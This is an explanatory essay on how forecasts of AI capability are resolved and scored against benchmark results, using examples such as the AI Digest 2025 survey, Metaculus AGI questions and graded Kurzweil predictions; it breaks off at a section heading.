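# Scoring forecasts of AI capability against benchmark results

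## What it takes to say that a forecast about AI came true

A capability forecast is a statement about what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by some future time. People have made such forecasts for about as long as the field has existed. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which give a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities. When the date arrives, someone has to decide whether the forecast came true or, if it named a quantity, what value the quantity took. That decision is the *resolution* of the forecast. The *resolution criteria* are the rules, written beforehand, for what evidence settles the forecast and how.

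For AI, the evidence is usually a score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. The score is typically the share of tasks a system got right.

A score sometimes settles whether a forecast came true. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda by Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), describes an example from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess already had a rating scale that nearly everyone accepted. But most forecasts about AI have concerned machine intelligence in general, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that no comparable metric exists for that.

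Ordinary words can also make a forecast hard to resolve. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish made from cultured animal product for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was still unclear how the bet should resolve, because its terms didn't specify what "regularly sell" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to decide.

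### Events, numbers, dates and scenarios

The simplest forecast is about whether an AI system will do X by a given day. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract because they set the terms on which forecasters agree to be scored. Besides resolving a question as Yes or No, its administrators can close it without scoring anyone. They resolve it as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and they annul it when the facts are clear but the question failed to provide for them.

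Other forecasts are numerical. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests fixing real software bugs, was 88%. The result was 80.9%, so the forecast was about seven points too high. Calling it true or false would require choosing a tolerance, such as five points either way, and the verdict would depend on that choice.

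A forecast can predict when AI will reach a given benchmark result or what result it will reach by a given date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes both kinds for a benchmark from METR, which rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. The median expert predicted that in 2030 a system would first succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, and that by the end of 2026 a system would be able to complete 3.4-hour tasks at the same success rate. The task-length forecast can be scored at the end of 2026, while the date forecast may stay open for years. A date forecast is wrong if the result comes earlier than predicted, just as it is if the result comes later.

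Narrative scenarios are the hardest to settle, because they describe a whole state of the world, and some parts of the description will turn out right and others wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, handles this by asking its members what share of the panel will later pick each scenario as the closest to reality. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, the institute reworded its report after critics objected that it had presented the answers as ordinary probabilities. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that AI in 2030 most closely resembles the "rapid" scenario. This is a forecast of how the panel will vote, which is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress.

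Many published predictions fit none of these forms until someone extracts a checkable claim from them. Armstrong and Sotala cite a prediction of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, and a reader must study the original paper to learn what would count as one. They recommend looking for the most reasonable testable version of a prediction, and they warn against making an opponent's claim stronger than it was or one's own weaker.

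### From a score to an ability

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into what it is supposed to measure, the task and the metric. GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school mathematics problems, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is to answer word problems briefly, and its metric is whether the answer exactly matches the right one. Multi-step reasoning is here the *construct*, the ability a test is meant to measure as distinct from the score it yields. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the test measures that ability. A *proxy* is a measurable result that stands in for what someone actually forecast, and a GSM8K score would be a proxy in any forecast about mathematical reasoning.

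Kearns (2026) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers often report benchmark results as though they were general capabilities. This mistake is easier to make when a benchmark is named after the capability it is meant to measure.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a single-author preprint, writes the dependence out as an equation. In slightly simplified form:

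score = h(ability; protocol, resources, judge) + error

*h* stands for a *benchmark version*, meaning one edition with its own tasks, corrections and scoring. The protocol is the way the testers prompt and equip the system, the resources are the amount of computation they allow it during the test, and the judge is whoever or whatever marks the answers. Costa uses the equation to show how many things other than ability can change a score, and does not estimate it from data.

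### Six points on which a result can miss

An invented example shows the gaps between a forecast and a benchmark result. Suppose someone forecast in 2025: "By the end of 2027, an AI system will be able to do a small company's bookkeeping as well as a qualified bookkeeper." In February 2028, a developer announces that its system scored 92% on LedgerTest, a benchmark of 300 bookkeeping exercises on which people scored 85%.

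The first thing to check is whether the benchmark measures the ability that was forecast. A bookkeeper chases missing receipts, notices when a supplier has billed twice and asks the owner about odd payments, but LedgerTest tests whether a system can assign transactions to accounts. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that called for better AI evaluations in 2025, said that high scores should go with high performance in the real domain and low scores with poor performance. Nobody has checked whether either is true of LedgerTest.

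A benchmark can test the right ability and still mislead, because it includes only a sample of the possible tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from an exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict performance on larger numbers. LedgerTest took its exercises from a textbook, where every receipt is present and legible. It is typical in this respect, since fewer than 10% of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

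A score also depends on the conditions of the test. The *harness* is the software around a model during a test, which supplies its tools and memory and sets its number of attempts. Changing it can change the score while the model stays the same. Open Philanthropy cites METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o1-preview, in which the model did significantly better after the testers altered the harness. A real bookkeeper files the accounts once, but in the LedgerTest run the system had ten attempts at each exercise, the developer counted the best one, and an employee restarted the system whenever it stalled. Costa points out that a test with a small fixed budget may instead understate what a system can do.

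The fourth point is the threshold, which in many forecasts is a comparison with people. The 85% on LedgerTest came from twelve accounting students who had twenty minutes and no software, but the forecast was about a qualified bookkeeper. In a real case, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and the experts with PhDs whom OpenAI had recruited scored 69.7%. Whether that makes the system better than experts depends on which experts took the test, what tools they had and how long they were given. Costa wants anyone reporting a human baseline to state the participants' expertise, give them the same tools and time as the machine, and report the baseline's uncertainty. Only 32.4% of the benchmark articles reviewed by Bean and colleagues compared results with a human baseline at all.

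The developer ran the test in December 2027 and published the result in February 2028. For questions about when something will happen, Metaculus counts the date on which the criteria were met, even if the evidence becomes conclusive later. By that rule, the LedgerTest result is in time. If the forecast had been about an announced result, the result would be two months late.

The last question is who verified the result. When Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, first appeared, leading models scored under 2%. OpenAI then reported about 25% for o3. Open Philanthropy repeated the figure but noted in a footnote that o3 had used far more computation, and that OpenAI had run the test itself and had access to the benchmark. This doesn't show that the figure is wrong, but a careful resolver would want an outsider to repeat the test. The scoring needs checking too,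 since Costa cites research in which the same answers received different scores when a different language model judged them. For LedgerTest, the only evidence is the developer's own report.

Whether the invented forecast came true depends on *match strictness*, which is how closely a result must fit a forecast's wording to count as fulfilling it. A lenient resolver would answer Yes because an AI system beat people at bookkeeping before the deadline, while a strict one would answer No because of flaws in the human comparison alone. An independent laboratory could close some of the gaps within a few weeks by rerunning LedgerTest with one attempt per exercise and recruiting qualified bookkeepers for comparison. Reruns would still not show whether the system can keep a company's books, because LedgerTest only tests assigning transactions to accounts.

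### Feasible, done and publicly shown

Anyone scoring a forecast must also decide what "will be able to" means. It could mean that somebody could produce the ability if they tried (*feasible*), that some system has performed the task (*done*), or that outsiders can examine the evidence for it (*publicly shown*).

Surveys of AI researchers have used different criteria. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the AI Impacts survey, told respondents to consider a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to", and to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey report unrelated to the 2020 research agenda of the same name, asked instead when milestones would be "achieved and made public". The two wordings can give different dates for the same milestone.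 If a laboratory takes eight months to build a system, the task was feasible under the first wording at least eight months before the system worked, and the laboratory may publish the result later still, or never.

"Publicly shown" is the easiest of these to resolve, because a search of the record can settle it. Feasibility matters more to anyone worried about what a laboratory could do next year, but the record can confirm it only after the fact and can hardly ever refute it. A result may be missing for too many other reasons, such as lack of interest. *Best practices for question writing* discusses a question about when an AI would play the video game Angry Birds at a superhuman level. There was a yearly competition, but few people seemed to care about it, and performance had declined. The date therefore depended on whether anyone with money and skill took up the problem, and hardly at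 all on how hard the game is for machines.

Gaps in testing are another explanation. Costa assembled records for 62 AI systems, 35 of them open-weight, meaning that anyone may download the trained model. His records contain no METR measurement of task length for any of those 35, but the missing measurements are not evidence that the systems can't complete tasks.

The lack of a published result is stronger evidence against an ability when a result would be more likely to be published if the ability existed. Suppose a resolver thinks it 50% likely that the ability exists, and thinks that if it did, there would be a 30% chance of a published result by now. Finding no result should lower the 50% only to about 41%. If the chance of publication were 95%, as it might be for a famous benchmark on which every large developer reports scores, finding no result should lower it to about 5%. Most forecasts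 that need a judgement call are nearer the first case, so a resolver who enters No whenever there is no published result is treating a question about ability as one about publication. Metaculus acknowledges the general problem that a heavy burden of proof for showing that something happened biases a question towards No.

### The two standard scores

Once a yes/no forecast has a verdict, arithmetic takes over. The *Brier score* is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

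Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

*N* is the number of forecasts, *f* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For a single forecast of 80%:

- the event happened: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event did not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Someone who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, which is a useful baseline. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains that Glenn Brier's original 1950 formula adds up the errors for both "happened" and "did not happen", so its scores are exactly twice as large. Comparing two published Brier scores therefore requires knowing which formula each one used.

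The *log score* uses only *p*, the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = ln(p)

Here higher is better, and zero is perfect. For the same forecast of 80%:

- the event happened: ln(0.8) = −0.22
- the event did not happen: ln(0.2) = −1.61

Some authors reverse the sign, so that lower scores are better. Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily. In Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a 99% forecast gets a log score of −0.01 if it proves right and −4.6 if it proves wrong.

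Neither formula specifies how to determine *o*, and the scores are very sensitive to it. Suppose a forecaster makes ten forecasts, and the result of one, given at 80%, is disputed. Changing that result from Yes to No worsens the forecaster's average Brier score by 0.06. Had the forecaster said 90% instead of 80% and been right, the average would have improved by 0.003. A single disputed result can therefore affect the average more than a considerable difference in forecasting skill.

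People who judge whether a forecast about AI came true take four broad positions. Some say it did only if a result satisfies the forecast's exact wording and written criteria. Others would have judges grade each forecast on a scale, with verdicts such as "mostly right". A third group would give no verdict and instead measure how far the forecast number or date was from the actual one, and how fast progress was compared with the predicted speed. The most sceptical group holds that a benchmark's name is no evidence that it measures the ability it names, so a score is evidence only of performance on the test's tasks until someone shows that it generalises.

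## The view that forecasts should be judged by their exact wording

People who judge forecasts by their exact wording want to settle the rules before anyone knows the result, then apply them as written even when the verdict looks silly. Their first argument is that without such rules, a forecast may be impossible to judge. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined how accurate people had been about events ten or more years away, but it yielded little, partly because past predictions were often too imprecise to judge.

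Suppose someone predicted in 2024 that AI would be "good at software engineering" by the end of 2025. An enthusiast could honestly point to the 80.9% score on SWE-bench Verified, while a sceptic could just as honestly point to the fifth of the problems that the best system still failed to solve. Whoever resolves this forecast has to choose a reading after the results are in, knowing which one favours the people they agree with. If the forecaster had named a benchmark and a score, they would have fixed the reading before anyone knew which side it would favour.

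Written criteria also let people who have never met the forecaster, and who distrust the resolver, check the verdict by applying the rules to the published score.

Exact wording also makes it possible to compare forecasters. *MATH* consists of free-response problems from mathematics contests, and *MMLU* consists of multiple-choice exam questions from secondary-school to postgraduate level. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares forecasts for both benchmarks from the forecasting company Hypermind, Metaculus, a large tournament and the writer. All the forecasts were for the best score on each benchmark by 30 June 2023. If each group had used its own idea of "good at mathematics", differences in their scores might have come from how the questions were resolved rather than how well each group forecast.

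### Writing criteria that can settle a forecast

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that publishes AI explainers and demonstrations, ran a survey asking people to forecast AI progress in 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) sets out the questions and their rules, which show what good criteria have to specify.

A question's wording first specifies the benchmark and its edition. *Cybench* consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The organisers thought its makers might swap in newer tasks, so they tied the question to those in the original paper of August 2024. For *RE-Bench*, METR's set of open-ended machine-learning problems, they asked about "the original 7" tasks.

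Criteria also need to specify the test conditions. On SWE-bench Verified, the organisers counted only a system's first attempt at each problem, because working engineers can't usually use the hidden tests that mark the answers to pick their best attempt. They therefore rejected the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3, which came from the best of five attempts. On RE-Bench, they accepted a score that came from the best of 128 half-hour attempts per task, because the whole run cost less than paying human engineers. "The best score" thus meant different things on different benchmarks within one survey, and forecasters had to read the rules to know which meaning applied.

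The source of a score also matters. OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 24% on FrontierMath, but the model's highest score in Epoch AI's tests was 18.7%. The survey used OpenAI's figure as the starting point and Epoch AI's testing for the final result, so the year's progress looks about five points smaller than it would on Epoch AI's numbers alone.

A forecast question should specify whether the event or its publication must happen by the deadline. For questions about how dangerous OpenAI judged its models to be, the organisers counted what the company had reported by 31 December 2025.

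The last element is a fallback for when something goes wrong. In her predictions for 2026 in Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, writes that AI will probably not match a top player at the video game *Slay the Spire 2*, provided that the AI's developer did not train it on guides to the game. If the developer did, the resolver should choose a similarly complicated game released later. She also sets a default computing budget of roughly what it would cost to pay a person for the same task.

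Exact criteria for the invented bookkeeping forecast might run like this:

> The question resolves Yes if an AI system scores at least 85% on the 300 exercises of LedgerTest 1.0 by 31 December 2027, with one attempt per exercise and no human help during the run. An organisation that did not develop the system must run the test and publish the score by 31 March 2028. If nobody runs it under these conditions, the administrators annul the question.

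A stranger could apply this wording in a few minutes. The developer's 92% would not count, because the system had ten attempts at each exercise and the developer ran the test. But the forecast no longer mentions the small company or its qualified bookkeeper.

### What 421 people predicted for 2025

The AI Digest survey drew 421 participants between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The participants were an unusual group, so their results are weak evidence of how AI researchers or the public would have done.

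| Benchmark | What the tasks are | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

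On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a strong human reference solution scores 1, so scores can exceed 1. Scores on the other four benchmarks are percentages of tasks solved.

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on OSWorld and Cybench. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations for the Cybench forecasts and suggests two reasons for the 20-point miss. Some people had not extrapolated existing trends. Others expected AI companies not to publish high hacking scores, which would attract unwelcome scrutiny. This second group was following the question's wording, since an unpublished score could not have counted.

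Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Among those who gave a usable range, the result fell inside it for 87% on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. The group looks reasonably calibrated, but everyone's range for a benchmark is checked against the same result, so five benchmarks provide only five tests of the group, not several hundred.

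OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so later respondents had information that earlier ones lacked. o3's reported score on FrontierMath exceeded the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. Anyone comparing two people's accuracy therefore has to check when each answered. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives separate rankings for people who answered before and after the announcement.

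The same questions appeared on Metaculus, where four early forecasters had a median of 77.3% for SWE-bench Verified, closer to the result than the survey's 88%. Four people are too few to show that Metaculus users are better forecasters, but anyone can compare the two forecasts because both groups answered the same question.

The survey also asked for forecasts of the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Annualized revenue is the latest month's revenue times twelve, which in a fast-growing company is much higher than the year's total. Cotra predicted $17 billion and later realised that she had misread the question as asking for the year's total, which was about $17 billion. She doesn't claim this as a success. She had probably reached her number by multiplying the survey's baseline, which was annualized,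 so comparing it with $30.4 billion was fair. A more lenient judge might have counted the $17 billion match in her favour, giving her credit for a forecast she hadn't really made.

Four more questions concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for rating the danger of its own models from Low to Critical. The survey asked whether OpenAI would report a higher rating in each of four areas by the end of 2025:

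| Risk area | Change in rating | Median probability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to High | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | None |

### Where the written rules ran out

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework that these four questions depended on. The organisers could still resolve two of them, because OpenAI had already reported Medium ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy. The new framework had no persuasion category and the organisers had no fallback, so they could not resolve the persuasion question or score even careful forecasts on it.

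The weapons question is more awkward for the exact-wording view. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve it as ambiguous, because OpenAI now tracked biological and chemical risks under a different definition. Epoch AI listed it as Yes in its table of final results and commented that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old framework's threshold. The result recorded at the end of the year therefore differed from the one expected in May, even though the question's wording was the same.

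Resolving the weapons question as Yes rather than annulling it makes a large difference to the Brier score. If the four median probabilities are treated as one person's forecasts, a Yes resolution gives an average score of 0.26 over the three resolved questions, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Annulling the question gives an average of 0.14 over the remaining two, which is much better than 0.25.

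The highest RE-Bench score, 1.13, belongs to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but the testers ran only five of the seven tasks. Its average over all seven would have been 0.95 if it had scored 0.5 on each of the missing two, or 1.24 if it had scored 1.5 on each. The close match between the forecast of 1.1 and the result of 1.13 could therefore be partly luck. A strict resolver would have looked for another system with a score on all seven tasks or annulled the question. Epoch AI also points out that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro if anyone had tested them.

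Cybench had a similar gap, but it didn't matter. Cotra notes that Anthropic had reimplemented only 39 of the 40 tasks and that its model solved 32 of them, or 82%. The full score would have been 80% or 82.5%, depending on the missing task, and the forecast of 62% was far too low either way. It seems reasonable to accept an incomplete result when the missing part couldn't change the conclusion. The RE-Bench result doesn't meet that condition if the conclusion is that forecasters were almost exactly right.

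Epoch AI first published the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. Its article still describes the forecast as fairly close. The correction also put the result above the human baseline of 72.4%, set by computer-science students, though by less than one task out of 369. The answer to a yes/no question about whether AI would beat those students would have changed from No to Yes.

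The May update misstated the starting ratings of OpenAI's earlier model, o1-preview. It listed the model as Medium for cybersecurity and Low for weapons, but the questions and Epoch AI's table listed it as Low for cybersecurity and Medium for weapons. The mistake did no harm because each question named the rating that would count as Yes. If the organisers had asked only whether the rating would "go up", a reader relying on the update would have thought that cybersecurity had to reach High.

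Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast, made all these decisions. He also chose the scoring method, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. The questions, rules and explanations are public, so a sceptic of fast progress can check his work, find the five-task RE-Bench score and discount it. The AI Futures Project and AI Digest opened another survey for 2026, which closed to new forecasts on 25 January 2026. It covers the whole year, so its final results are not yet available.

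### The same questions for experts and superforecasters

Fixed criteria are most clearly useful for comparing groups. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 169 people. Some were experts in areas such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting many kinds of events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by the middle of that year.

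Three of them concerned MATH, MMLU and *QuALITY*, a test of answering questions about long texts. AI systems scored higher on all three than the participants had expected. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
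| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The results surprised both groups, the superforecasters more than the experts. On these figures, the average log score was −1.25 for the experts and −2.20 for the superforecasters, which means the experts typically gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability. The institute's figures for a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad show the same pattern.

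This is weaker evidence than it appears. The same wave of improvement in language models drove all three results, so a forecaster who missed it would have been wrong about all three. Across all 38 questions, which included renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The tournament shows that superforecasters were too cautious about AI benchmarks in 2022, but not that AI experts forecast better in general.

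Judging forecasts by their exact wording also prevents a false generalisation about QuALITY. Forecasters in the tournament underestimated progress on the benchmark, but Metaculus users overestimated it. *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (elifland, 2022) asked them for a January 2025 score, and they forecast 80.6 when the result was 69.7. The Metaculus question covered only the hard subset of QuALITY and used a particular scoring formula, so a judge who went by the benchmark's name alone could have picked either result.

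Even a fully specified question needs someone to look up the answer. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022) had a final due date of 30 June 2025, but in November 2025 the page still listed it as waiting for resolution.

### A third of fifteen problems

LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of competitive-programming problems. Its makers keep adding new problems so that AI systems can't have seen the answers in training. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* came out, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems on the first attempt, without external tools, and none of the hard ones.

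In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to predict the best accuracy any system would reach on the hard problems. The median expert's forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes this as a sign that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

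Under the question's rules, the best score so far stands, so the answer can't drop below 33% even if later sets of problems are harder and the scores on them are lower. A forecast of 14% was therefore too low.

How much this reveals about AI ability is less clear. According to a reader's comment under the institute's post, the hard set contained 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. If the 15 are a random sample of all such problems, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share that GPT-5.2 could solve runs from about 15% to 58%. The commenter also says that at the time of the survey, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The commenter thinks the increase from this combined total of three to five is a better guide to overall progress than the larger increase from one to five.

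Keeping only the best score also biases results upward. A system that can solve 14% of hard problems in the long run, exactly as the median expert predicted, would solve five or more in a set of 15 about 5% of the time. If five equally able systems each took a different set, the chance that at least one of them did so would be about 22%. These figures treat the problems as equally hard and the attempts as independent, which is only roughly true. As developers test more systems on more sets, the record will tend to rise even if the systems are no more capable.

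A defender of exact wording would answer that the forecasters knew the rule. The institute wanted a prediction of the highest published score, and anyone who predicted the typical ability of a good system answered a different question. I think this argument justifies scoring the experts by the exact wording, but it doesn't show that they misjudged how fast AI is improving, because five solved problems are weak evidence of that.

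### Four tests under one name

The difficulties increase when a question combines several tests. Anthony (2020) put such a question to Metaculus users in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*. About 1,700 of them had answered it by October 2025, when their estimate was October 2027. By July 2026, the estimate had moved to August 2028.

An earlier version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, used the grander name but gives a definition in terms of four tests. A single system had to be able to:

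- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college-admission exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
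- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

In February 2026 the technology commentator Ethan Mollick claimed that AI had met all but the last condition. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), a brief news item and a weak source, gives his list: GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 for the SAT. Even if each claim is right, the list names three systems, and the question requires a single one. A newer model could probably match these results, but someone would still have to show it. Compliance with the limit on SAT exams in the training data is harder to show, because developers train large models on huge amounts of text from the web and outsiders can rarely count the exams in it.

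The Loebner Prize, a Turing test contest, last ran in 2019. The question can still be resolved because its author wrote "of the type that would win" the prize and did not require a system to win it, but resolvers must decide what that type is. Metaculus' administrators read it as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, which is much harder than fooling casual users. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. Whether Mollick's claim about GPT-4.5 holds therefore depends on which kind of Turing test the model passed.

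Developers may take as little interest in *Montezuma's Revenge* as they did in Angry Birds, so this condition could remain unmet long after a system is capable of meeting it. The earlier version of the question partly addresses this by accepting a confident and credible statement from the developers in place of a demonstration. The resolution date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the judges accept it only later. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote, so even the most elaborate criteria in this section can depend on personal judgement.

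### A correct verdict on the wrong question

Critics object that a resolver can follow a question's wording exactly and still fail to answer what people wanted to know. Suppose that in 2027 an AI system can do most office jobs but nobody has tested it on an Atari game. Under the Metaculus criteria, it would not count as weakly general AI. A system that passed all four tests but couldn't keep a small company's books would count, and anyone who read only the question's title would be misled.

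The survey's questions have the same weakness. Its organisers included RE-Bench to indicate whether AI can automate AI research. Epoch AI cautions that the benchmark's tasks are tidy, with quick feedback and little happening in parallel, whereas real research involves millions of lines of code. A forecaster could predict the score to within 0.03 and still know almost nothing about whether AI can automate research. The questions on OpenAI's ratings were about what the company would report, which depends on its incentives and definitions as well as on how dangerous its models are.

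Defenders can reply that the mismatch is visible in advance. Anyone who thinks an Atari game is a poor test of general intelligence can say so when the question opens and write a better question. Organisers can also ask several questions about the same subject, as AI Digest did when it asked about revenue alongside benchmark scores. If a judge instead tries to answer the "real" question afterwards, critics will find it much harder to spot a mistake, because they have no written rule to compare the verdict with.

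This reply is convincing for new questions, but it does little for the many forecasts that people have already made in ordinary words. Someone who translates such a forecast into exact criteria after the result is known has all the freedom that fixed criteria were supposed to remove.

Organisers don't always apply the exact wording either, sometimes with good reason. The revenue question covered the publicly reported revenue of three companies, including xAI. xAI acquired the social network X during 2025, so a literal reading would have counted X's advertising income in a question about AI. Binksmith and colleagues announced that they would estimate xAI's AI-related revenue instead. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has defended this kind of flexibility for technology prizes. Cohn reports that one of Shieber's five principles for such prizes is to apply the spirit of the rules rather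 than the letter, but another is that the public should be able to inspect the results.

Departing from a forecast's wording does the least damage when organisers announce the change before the result is known, as happened with xAI, and also publish the result under the literal reading. For RE-Bench, that means recording "1.13 on five of the seven tasks" and leaving open how close the forecast was on all seven.

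## The view that forecasts should be graded on a scale by judges

Most predictions about AI are a sentence or a paragraph in a book, talk or blog post that makes several claims, some of them vague. Some people accept that resolving such forecasts takes judgement, and try to make it systematic by having judges compare each forecast with what happened and rate it on a scale from true to false.

Supporters of this view mainly object that yes/no verdicts discard how nearly a forecast came true. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them a year later. In 2025 it predicted that an AI-driven cyberattack would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN, and that a game generated by AI in real time would become the year's most-watched title on Twitch, a video-streaming site. AI risks did reach the UN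 Security Council in September 2026, though apparently not because of an attack. Twitch's top five titles were all conventional games such as *League of Legends*. A strict resolver would enter No for both forecasts, but the scorecard in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) calls the UN forecast a partial and the Twitch forecast a miss.

Strict verdicts also favour vague forecasts. Suppose one person predicts that AI will "transform customer service", and another predicts which tasks it will take over, in which countries and by how much. The detailed forecast is more useful, but it can fail in many more ways. If five of its six details prove right, the strict verdict is still No, and the forecaster may be vaguer next time.

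### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in detail what the world would be like in 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *How We're Predicting AI*, divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. He asked volunteers to rate each one as True, Weakly True, Cannot Decide, Weakly False or False, and published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). According to his notes on the method, also titled *Assessing Kurzweil*, 18 people volunteered and nine submitted ratings. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order, so those who stopped early didn't all rate the same ones. A second group rated the predictions through Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points.

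Kurzweil had already graded his own predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* lists his verdicts on 108 predictions from the book, and he later reviewed what he counted as 147 in *How My Predictions Are Faring*.

| Who judged | Share judged true or mostly true |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil, on 108 predictions | 94% |
| Kurzweil, on 147 predictions | 86% |
| Armstrong, on ten chosen at random | 50% |
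| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 30% |

Part of the gap exists because Kurzweil gave himself credit for predictions that came true late. He called 13 of the 108 predictions "essentially correct" because they came true within a few years of 2009. Luu's *futurist predictions* quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who divided the larger count into 115 correct predictions and 12 that were off by a year or two. Without the late ones, Kurzweil's shares fall to 82% and 78%, still almost twice what Armstrong's volunteers gave him.

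The rest must come from how the judges read the sentences or what they believed about the world in 2009. A reader who discussed the results with Armstrong thought Kurzweil called a product "common" once it was on sale, however few people owned it. Another suggested that the volunteers might not have known how widespread some technologies had become, but nobody tested either explanation.

The 12-point gap between the two groups of volunteers is more worrying for this view, because neither group was defending its own record. The result within Armstrong's group was steady. Although one volunteer had rated all 172 statements, weighting each person equally, rather than each rating, made very little difference. A panel can therefore produce a stable score that another panel wouldn't reproduce.

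### How to count a prediction

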